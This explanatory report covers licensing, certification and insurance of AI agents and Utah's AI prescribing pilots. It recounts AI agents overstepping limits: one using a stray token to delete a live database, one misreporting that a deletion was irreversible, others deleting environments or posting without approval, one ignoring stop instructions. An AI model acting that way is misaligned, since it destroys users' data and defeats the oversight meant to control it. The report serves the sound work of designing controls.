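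The two kinds of limit differ in what happens when the agent attempts the forbidden action. If the retailer only tells its agent never to refund more than $50, an attempt to refund $80 will succeed. If the payment system enforces the limit, the agent gets an error message. This is why the Forum's template requires a technical control for every limit before release.

According to Vanlightly, Lemkin recovered his data with a rollback, although the agent had told him that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback would reverse database changes. Writing a recovery section for a licence would have led someone to that documentation beforehand. An organisation should never rely on an agent's own account of whether its mistake is reversible.

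### PocketOS and the forgotten key

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent had been working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, roughly the equivalent of a disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required a token, a digital key that proves a program may use an account, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete data. The agent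 sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the volume that held the live data.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing records from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data within days, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. The lasting damage was much smaller than Crane first feared, though the businesses still had a weekend of disruption.

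*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, is Railway's own account. Crane was angry with Railway and had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab works for Railway, so the points they agree on are probably reliable. They agree that the agent found the token by itself, that nobody asked it to delete anything and that Railway's system carried out the deletion request at once.

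Crane says every Railway token gave complete control. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate backups elsewhere for disaster recovery.

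The agent was using PocketOS's own permissions, though nobody had given it the token. A "staging only" licence would have described a boundary that did not exist, because the agent could read files containing keys to other systems. Writing the licence might have prompted someone to look for stray keys. But Crane did not know how powerful this token was, so the licence could easily have listed it as a key for managing web addresses. Somebody would have had to test the token to find out what it could do.

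Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own already included written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. The list is good evidence that the rules had reached the model, but weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Crane's conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" does not depend on the confession.

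Railway enforced a safeguard, but only on one route. A person who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, while deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Safeguards in other tools can have the same weakness. Prisma, which makes database software, says that since August 2025 its command-line tool has detected popular AI agents and enforced a version of the rule that a person must confirm before an agent empties a database. That would not have stopped an agent that sent its request straight to the hosting company. Whoever tests a limit should therefore try every route to the same action.

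Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and now delays the deletion of backups. PocketOS could not have made this change by writing a better licence, since the system belonged to its supplier. The new rule applies to people, scripts and agents alike, so it does not depend on how careful any of them is, but it does depend on someone noticing the deletion in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the delay would not help if an agent deleted an archive that nobody opened until the following week.

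### Amazon's disputed outage

The evidence for the Amazon case is thinner. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December (summarised in The Standard). Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the *Financial Times* also found that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody else had to approve their changes. It reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

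Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change, and called the claim about a second AWS event "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

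Both versions agree that Kiro was working through an engineer's role that had more access than anyone expected, which is the most important fact for a licence. Amazon presents this as a reason not to blame the AI, and it is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But a person may have excessive access for years and never use it, because they know better than to delete a live system to solve a small problem, whereas an agent is more likely to try. An internal licence that gave Kiro its own narrower role would have removed the excess access, provided that somebody configured the role correctly.

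There is less dispute that a checkpoint was missing, because Amazon has since required another employee to review access to live systems. The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access for agents. If the reviewers approve requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the new rule will catch few mistakes. Amazon's leadership had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use Kiro each week, which encourages staff to use it but not to question whether it should have the access it asks for.

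The following month, after a run of failures on Amazon's retail website, internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting that discussed the incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Whichever account is right, a rule that an incident triggers re-authorisation works only if the incident report records the agent's involvement. A company that files every such case under user error would never reopen the licence under that rule.

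### Failures that a written licence would not have stopped

A signed licence would probably have made little difference during the failures at Replit and PocketOS. Both agents already had written rules against what they did, and a licence would have repeated those rules in a document the agents could not read. Licensing could have helped earlier by making someone ask what the agent could access and how to undo its actions, but only if that person then changed the permissions.

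Sometimes the written limit is too vague to prevent the damage. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 ordinary-looking folders that pointed back to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so some details may be wrong. If it is accurate, the agent was trying to follow its instructions, and a licence for "the test copy only" would not have helped. An account with read-only access to the originals would have stopped the deletion.

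Enforced limits on an agent's actions also leave a gap, because the agent can give bad advice to a person with wider permissions. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent in March 2026 to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed it, which for almost two hours let engineers see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* adds that Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

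Meta's spokesperson emphasised that the agent had only answered a question, but posting to the forum was itself an action, and the engineer had not approved it. An approval step before posting would have given the engineer a chance to spot the error, though probably not a very good one, because the engineer had asked the agent for help with the question.

The control should have been on the change that exposed the data. If a second engineer must review every change to data access, the review applies whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old web page. Amazon's retail business had a similar problem in the same month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) linked an outage to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A licence for an agent that gives technical advice should therefore limit which sources it may use as well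 as which systems it may change.

### Agents that nobody approved

An employee who installs an agent without asking bypasses licensing. Some people who do this understand the risks. Futurism also reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent control of her computer, and it nearly wiped her email inbox despite her instructions to stop.

Microsoft's approach is to find such agents and isolate them. It says administrators can use its register to quarantine an unsanctioned agent, so that employees cannot find it and it cannot connect to other agents or company systems. Finding an agent is harder than isolating it. The April slides describe "partial blind spots" in monitoring, and the team they assign to look after agents now includes the administrators who manage employees' laptops. By August, Agent 365 could also cover agents that run on a user's own machine.

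Even a good register can miss an agent that uses a person's token. Railway's system treated the PocketOS agent's request like one from any ordinary script, because the token was valid. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, but this makes an agent easier to recognise only when it uses that identity.

Limits in the system an agent uses are more dependable, because they apply whether or not anyone knows about the agent. The kitchenware retailer's payment system will reject a refund above $500 from any agent, licensed or not. But an unapproved agent running on a supervisor's login could pay refunds of up to $500, ten times what the licensed agent may pay alone. The retailer could prevent much of this by making supervisors confirm each payment on a phone, which an agent on their computer cannot reach. Crane asked that any destructive operation require a similar confirmation that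 an agent could not complete by itself.

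## Certificates issued by outside bodies

A certificate is an outside assessor's statement that an agent met a standard. An organisation can use it as evidence when deciding whether to license the agent internally, but the certificate does not itself authorise the agent to do anything. Buyers have good reason to want certificates because they often cannot inspect a supplier's code or data. Most firms in the UK survey relied on vendors' assurances for their most important outside systems. An assessor with proper access could test an agent once and share the result with every buyer, much as FedRAMP does for cloud services.

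Academics have proposed certificates for how independently an agent acts and for how well it follows an industry's rules. Companies can already buy AIUC-1, a commercial certificate tied to insurance.

### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from the agent's capability. A simple agent that does calculations unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each step. The user may be a person or another AI agent.

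Each level takes its name from the user's role. The refund examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and runs the work | Directs everything | Summarises a complaint when a clerk clicks a button |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the user | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time | Checks the courier record while the clerk writes to the customer |
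| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent or asks for changes, but may be unable to take over | Asks the clerk whether a scratch counts as damage |
| L4 | Approver | Involves the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Approves or rejects | Decides on a refund and asks the clerk to confirm it |
| L5 | Observer | Does everything, including finding ways round obstacles | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | Pays the refund, which the clerk can see in a log |

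L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart. In the paper's example, a user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI. An L3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

An agent's level indicates little about how much damage it can do. The kitchenware retailer's agent needs approval only for payments above $50, so it is roughly an L4 agent. It would still be L4 if the retailer raised that limit to $5,000. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools as a separate matter, which they call agency. A buyer would need to know both the agent's level and its agency.

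L4 also depends on an attentive approver, and the experiments with human reviewers give little reason to assume one. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting an inattentive user to gain more autonomy.

### The autonomy case

To get a certificate, a developer would give the assessor a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case. An autonomy case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Like a safety case, it sets out objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, supporting evidence and the scope within which the arguments hold.

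The objective for the retailer's agent might be that it never pays more than $50 without a sign-off. The argument would be that the payment system rejects such payments, and the evidence would be a record of attempts to make them. The scope would be version 3 of the agent, working with the retailer's order database.

The assessor would then run private tests. If the results matched the case, it would issue the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised agent or case. Feng and colleagues suggest that the assessor could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluator METR, or a company, but they do not settle who would pay.

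It is hard to show that an agent will never exceed a given level of autonomy. When the PocketOS agent had a login problem, it used a key it had found instead of asking its user, so it briefly behaved like an L5 agent. If an agent does this once in 1,000 tasks, an assessor who runs 500 tests has about a 61% chance of never seeing it.

Feng and colleagues also sketch an "assisted evaluation" for measuring the level. The assessor sets a pass mark and first runs the agent without help. If the agent falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, and in later rounds gives advice and then shares the work. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach the pass mark. The evaluation could take five rounds, though the assessor can save time by starting at the expected level.

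The method seems to measure the wrong thing for an autonomy case. Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision 80% of the time alone and 96% of the time with an approver, and the pass mark is 95%. The method would rate it L4. This result shows that the agent needs an approver, but the case has to show that the agent will wait for one. An agent that pays the wrong refunds without asking anybody could get the same rating. A payment system that blocks unapproved refunds would be much better evidence.

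### The Trust Certificate

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that covers an agent's authority as well as its autonomy. It describes a Vietnamese bank that used an agent to screen new customers in shadow mode, meaning that the agent's answers had no effect. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A simulation test then flagged the rule. The bank, not the vendor, would have been liable for the missed matches.

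The Trust Certificate starts from a formal operating envelope, written ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩, in which each letter stands for one kind of limit. The paper's example is an agent that helps a US financial company follow anti-money-laundering rules.

| Element | What it limits | The compliance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π, permissions | The actions the agent may take | Flag suspicious activity, file reports on large cash transactions and suspicious activity, and escalate. It may not approve loans or make trades. |
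| Σ, domain scope | The subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, identity checks and sanctions |
| Φ, safety properties | Conditions that must hold every time | Never tell customers that the company has reported them as suspicious. Always verify identity before giving access to an account. |
| Γ, governance constraints | The regulations that bind its decisions | US reporting regulations and regulators' guidance |
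| Λ, autonomy level | How independently it may act | Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, so it acts within its limits and escalates when it is unsure |

The autonomy scale differs from the one Feng and colleagues use. Level 2 here is closest to their L4.

An agent complies with the envelope if every step of its run is a permitted action, on a permitted subject, that satisfies all the safety properties and regulations. The formula leaves out Λ, so an agent that acted without a required approval would still comply unless another element also required that approval.

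The test scenarios come from an ontology, a structured model of an industry that lists its roles, regulations and performance measures. For each regulation, the generator writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect and reject a violation. If the rule contains a number, the generator adds cases above and below it. For example, US companies must report cash transactions above $10,000, so the tests might include deposits of $9,999 and $10,001. The generator also writes a scenario for each performance measure and, for each permitted action, attacks that try to trick the agent into breaking its limits. So far this is mostly a design. The existing software fills in templates and relies on people to curate the results.

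Another AI model judges the agent's responses, and the share of scenarios it passes determines the verdict.

| Pass rate | Verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Approved | The agent may go live |
| 80% to just under 95% | Conditional | An authorised person must review it first |
| Under 80% | Rejected | The system blocks it |

A single pass rate can hide the most serious failures. Suppose the compliance agent fails 10 of 200 scenarios. Its 95% pass rate is enough for approval, even if in all 10 it told customers that the company had reported them. The envelope prohibits this in every case, but it is weighted the same as any other mistake in the verdict. Tuan and Sanyal call the thresholds illustrative and have not checked them against real incidents.

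*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed, revocable certificate that regulators' and insurers' software could read as permission to operate in a particular field and jurisdiction. A deployment would receive scores for risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. It would be approved only if its lowest score cleared the local threshold, so a strong score could not make up for a weak one.

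### What the pilot of the Trust Certificate found

Tuan and Sanyal tested only the scenario generator in their certification process, to see whether the ontology produces better tests than simpler methods do. They generated 60 sets of 30 scenarios for US fintech, insurance and healthcare and for Vietnamese banking and insurance. They checked the sets against 125 regulatory requirements and ran them on agents with 25 deliberately inserted faults. One fault was an instruction to keep loans up to 30 days overdue in the safest category, when the Vietnamese limit is 10 days.

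| What the generator received | Requirements covered | Faults caught when the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and the industry's name | 41% | 48% |
| Invented types of user, combined with types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Extracts from the ontology as ordinary text | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology gave clearly better coverage than the invented users, but its leads over the other two methods could be due to chance. Its scenarios were also slightly more specific to the industry. It did not help to catch faults, which is the result that matters most for a certificate. A test set can include a question about every rule without any of those questions exposing the agent's mistake.

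When two other models generated the scenarios, the ontology still scored higher than the invented users, but its coverage fell to 40% with one model and 30% with the other. Its fault detection rose to 51% and 56%, so its last place in the table for fault detection may be specific to the first model.

Under the design, a valid certificate must cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the best method covered about half. Each set had only 30 scenarios, so larger sets might cover more. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate needed for approval.

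The scores themselves are also open to doubt. The same AI model wrote the main scenarios and judged the answers, and the same person designed both the ontology and the checklist. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The paper discloses all of this and reports the unfavourable results in full. But because the platform generates the tests, judges the answers and controls the release, an independent assessor would have to do at least the judging before a buyer could treat the certificate as an outside opinion.

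### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's July 2026 response to the FSB's consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists all the requirements. There are 51 in force, some of them optional.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data, and keep customers' data apart |
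| Security | 10 | Detect attacks, including instructions hidden in text that the agent reads |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts and restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name who approves each kind of change, keep logs and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or to make weapons of mass destruction |

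Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its scope, invented facts, misuse of tools, vulnerability to attack, and any other risks the company has defined. The company's controls are audited once a year.

AIUC's response gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. To meet the standard, the company would have to show that the agent can call only approved tools, that the payment system has rate or transaction limits and that it logs each call. An outside tester would then try to make the agent pay refunds it should not. These requirements and tests cover much of section D in the retailer's licence, where the engineers turn the written limits into controls.

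The standard is less demanding about human oversight. Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional supplement, and the requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let users pause or stop the agent are also optional. AIUC may be right not to rely on human approvers, given how many dangerous requests they let through, but a way to stop the agent seems too basic to be optional.

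Like an ATO, the standard has no general requirement that an agent do its job well. Unless the company had listed wrongful refusals among its own risks, the quarterly tests would not catch a refund agent that turned away honest customers.

### Who has been certified

The certified companies mostly sell agents to other businesses. UiPath, which makes automation software, announced its certificate in March 2026 after more than 2,000 tests. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help auditors, followed in May. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and Intercom, which sells customer-service software, describes more than 1,000 scenarios. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register lists the customer-service company Ada (*STAR Registry Listing for Ada*). *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting-software company BlackLine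 announced its certificate on 18 November.

The number of tests is a poor guide to quality, since 5,000 variations on an easy attack are less informative than 50 hard attacks. A buyer should ask how many tests UiPath's agents failed and what happened after each failure, because the company's announcement gives neither.

In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC to offer what they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' established report on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Buyers already ask software vendors for SOC 2 reports, so many will probably come across AIUC-1 this way.

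### Who pays the assessor

A company that wants a certificate chooses an accredited auditor and the agent to submit. The auditor collects evidence on the company's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The work has been divided this way since February 2026, when the compliance firm Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the controls audit.

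Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out conflicts of interest in the certification. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Auditors compete for repeat business, so a strict one may lose clients. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Federal programme managers who shop for a lenient authorising official have a similar incentive, but they do not pay the official.

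AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas separate bodies accredit the auditors for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) describes receiving provisional accreditation in the summer, auditing the customer-service company Cresta while AIUC watched, and becoming fully accredited in November. This is a reasonable way to check an auditor's competence, but it doesn't address AIUC's own interest in issuing more certificates.

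AIUC is also close to the companies it tests. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes, from Schellman's side, a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's team looks for gaps in the company's controls, helps to fix them and then tests the result. UiPath helped to write the standard that it later met. Fieldguide holds a certificate and sells a platform that auditors can use for AIUC-1 audits. AIUC would struggle to count as an independent validator by the banks' standard. But these ties don't show that AIUC passed an agent it should have failed, and advice from someone who knows the tests may well make an agent safer.

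AIUC's public statements differ on how much certification shows. In Fieldguide's announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later AIUC told the FSB, in a document that lists Dattani as a contributor, that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. Buyers should rely on the second statement.

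### Insurance as a check on the certifier

AIUC's founders argue that insurance answers the conflict-of-interest objection, because the losses fall on AIUC if it certifies a bad agent and then insures it. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and a Schellman auditor, say that the cover is provided through the Lloyd's of London insurance market and that the tester therefore has a financial stake. ElevenLabs was the first company to buy a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do when its customers use them.

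AIUC's stake in insured losses is an improvement on the position of credit-rating agencies, which had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. The size of the improvement depends on how AIUC and the insurers at Lloyd's divide those losses. If AIUC mainly earns fees and the insurers pay most of the claims, it has much less incentive to certify carefully. AIUC also has a stake only when a certified company buys the insurance.

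Even an insurer that bears the full cost of claims has reasons to accept a weak agent. If it earns $60,000 a year from a vendor whose agent has a 2% chance of causing a $2 million claim, its expected loss is $40,000, so it makes money on average. If the agent gets worse, the insurer can raise the premium instead of turning the vendor away. The insurer also pays only for harm that somebody claims for. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund will rarely sue, so thousands of such mistakes might cost the insurer nothing.

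Insurers sometimes refuse to cover AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla tests models before offering cover and avoids medical diagnostics and mental-health applications. It also describes a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to take a special policy instead. A refusal like Armilla's does not prohibit an agent, but it may discourage a cautious company from using one.

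Some new insurance policies make the internal licence more useful. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell will sell to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. The policy is designed to cover losses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. A business that has never written down what its agent may do would find it hard to show that the agent exceeded its authority.

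*The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that three other insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. According to an executive at the insurance broker Aon, insurers can absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They worry more about a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. Certification has the same weakness, because if AIUC's tests miss a fault in a model that many certified agents share, all their certificates will be wrong. AIUC itself warned the FSB that relying on a few assessors or methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

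### When the model or the tools change

The certificates differ most in how they treat changes. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or setting can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then repeat the process, perhaps more quickly if the change is small. Tuan and Sanyal would use a digital signature to tie their certificate to one version of the code, model and ontology, so changing any of them would automatically invalidate it.

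A rule that automatically voids a certificate whenever the agent changes is hard to evade, but it could be impractical for a product that changes often. If a vendor adjusts its agent every week and a full assessment takes at least four weeks, the agent would never have a valid certificate.

AIUC-1 is less strict. The company has to list the changes that need approval, such as a new model or a major rewrite of the agent's instructions, name someone to approve each kind, and run its own tests before release. None of the 51 requirements calls for a new outside test at that point. If a vendor replaced the model the day after a quarterly test, the new version could run for almost three months before an outsider examined it. At the kitchenware retailer, which receives 240 small refund requests a day, the agent would handle about 21,600 of them in 90 days.

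In its response to the FSB, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after changes to, for example, its model, tools, permissions or scale, and focus on the controls affected. This is a sensible compromise, but the buyer has to do the reassessment and again depends on the vendor to report the change.

### What a certificate shows about the buyer's setup

Suppose the retailer buys a certified refund agent. The assessor tested the agent with a payment key that allowed refunds of up to $100, but the retailer's engineer connects it with a key that allows refunds of any size, because that key was available. The agent is the same and the certificate is accurate, but the $100 limit that made the test results reassuring is gone. The two missed sanctions matches at the Vietnamese bank also came from a configuration error, so a test of the product under different settings might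 not have found the error.

AIUC acknowledged to the FSB that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that the buyer has configured and controlled a particular use properly. It also said that the institution, not the assessor, decides whether the risk is acceptable. The limits of a provider's certificate are especially important for companies such as ElevenLabs, whose customers deploy the agents themselves.

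Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A vague description such as "the agent" usually means that the certificate does not cover what the buyer will use. Zeltser also warns that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results as well.

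With those details, the retailer might reasonably accept the vendor's tests of whether hidden instructions can mislead the agent, provided it uses the same model and instructions. It would still have to test everything that depends on its own systems, such as whether its payment key rejects a refund of $500.01, whether a second refund on the same order goes through, and whether the duty manager can cut the agent off.

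A buyer could also have its own deployment certified. Sigman describes AIUC-1 as an assessment of specific deployments and recommends it both to organisations that build agents and to those that use them in regulated industries. Certifying the deployment would answer most of the objection about configuration. A bank might find several weeks of assessment worthwhile for an agent that can freeze customers' cards, but a small shop whose agent can refund up to £100 probably would not.

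## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Even a certified AI agent cannot lawfully prescribe medicine, because the law reserves that work for doctors and a few other licensed professionals. Utah has made exceptions for specific companies. Since January 2026 it has let an AI from the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Since 5 October it has also let an AI from Nolla Health, another startup, issue new prescriptions for acne. Both companies needed the state's agreement before starting, so this is external approval.

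### An agreement not to enforce the rules

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator relaxes particular rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended in 2026) provides its legal basis and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company whose product conflicts with a state rule, but the agency that enforces the rule must sign too. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

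An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan to monitor the risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers examine the proposal, and the company supplies a working copy of the product that officials test by attacking it. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time.

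Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title. In it, the Division promises to take no action over the AI authorising renewals, provided that Doctronic keeps to the terms. The Division also promises to take no action against a Doctronic physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the physician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

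The second promise weakens one of the state's reassurances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician's name appears on every refill, "so there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". An injured patient can still sue, but the body that would normally discipline the physician has agreed not to do so for this kind of prescription.

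The agreement also cannot change federal law. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA keeping to that position.

In practice, a Utah agreement works much like a licence, although the state insists it is not an endorsement or approval. It covers a named product and a list of permitted medicines, sets conditions and an expiry date, and can be withdrawn. But it specifies no model version, and nobody in the state government accepts the remaining risk, whereas a federal official does so when signing an Authorization to Operate. The Act says the state is not responsible for losses, and Doctronic must protect the office and the Division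 against claims.

Utah also takes the unusual step of letting an AI start work partly to find out whether it should be allowed to, whereas doctors pass examinations before getting a licence. The office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence, because the results can show whether the underlying rule needs to change.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including birth control and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It can renew a prescription for another 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot change the dose, start a new treatment or renew a controlled substance. The service costs the patient $4.

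Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone replacement. She proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software checks the label against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether she has had the blood tests her treatment requires. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it sends the case to a physician. She or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

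Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription for something like a thyroid drug, where the doctor has to notice what has changed since last year rather than diagnose a new problem.

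### How Nolla prescribes for acne

Nolla's AI makes a bigger decision because no clinician has chosen the treatment beforehand. Patients pay about $5 a month, scan their faces with an app and answer questions about their health. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends a prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026)).

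The limits are much tighter than Doctronic's. Only adults with mild to moderate acne qualify. The AI cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin (Accutane), and it must block or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. According to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, the company justifies the service by saying that Utahns wait 61 days on average to see a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none.

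Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). In internal tests, the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The company produced this evidence itself, but the evidence at least concerns the task the AI now does.

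### How the supervision loosens

In both pilots, physicians check everything at first and less later. The pilots use promotion gates like the World Economic Forum's, except that a regulator has to agree before the company passes the first gate.

| | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: review before sending | A physician checks every renewal until a group of medicines reaches 250 prescriptions | Two Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
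| Stage 2: review afterwards | Physicians check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians check the prescriptions for the next 400 patients, weekly |
| Stage 3: sampling | Physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases each quarter | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |
| Condition for leaving stage 1 | Meeting benchmarks, for which the signed agreement gives no pass marks, and the office's approval | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that must block a prescription |

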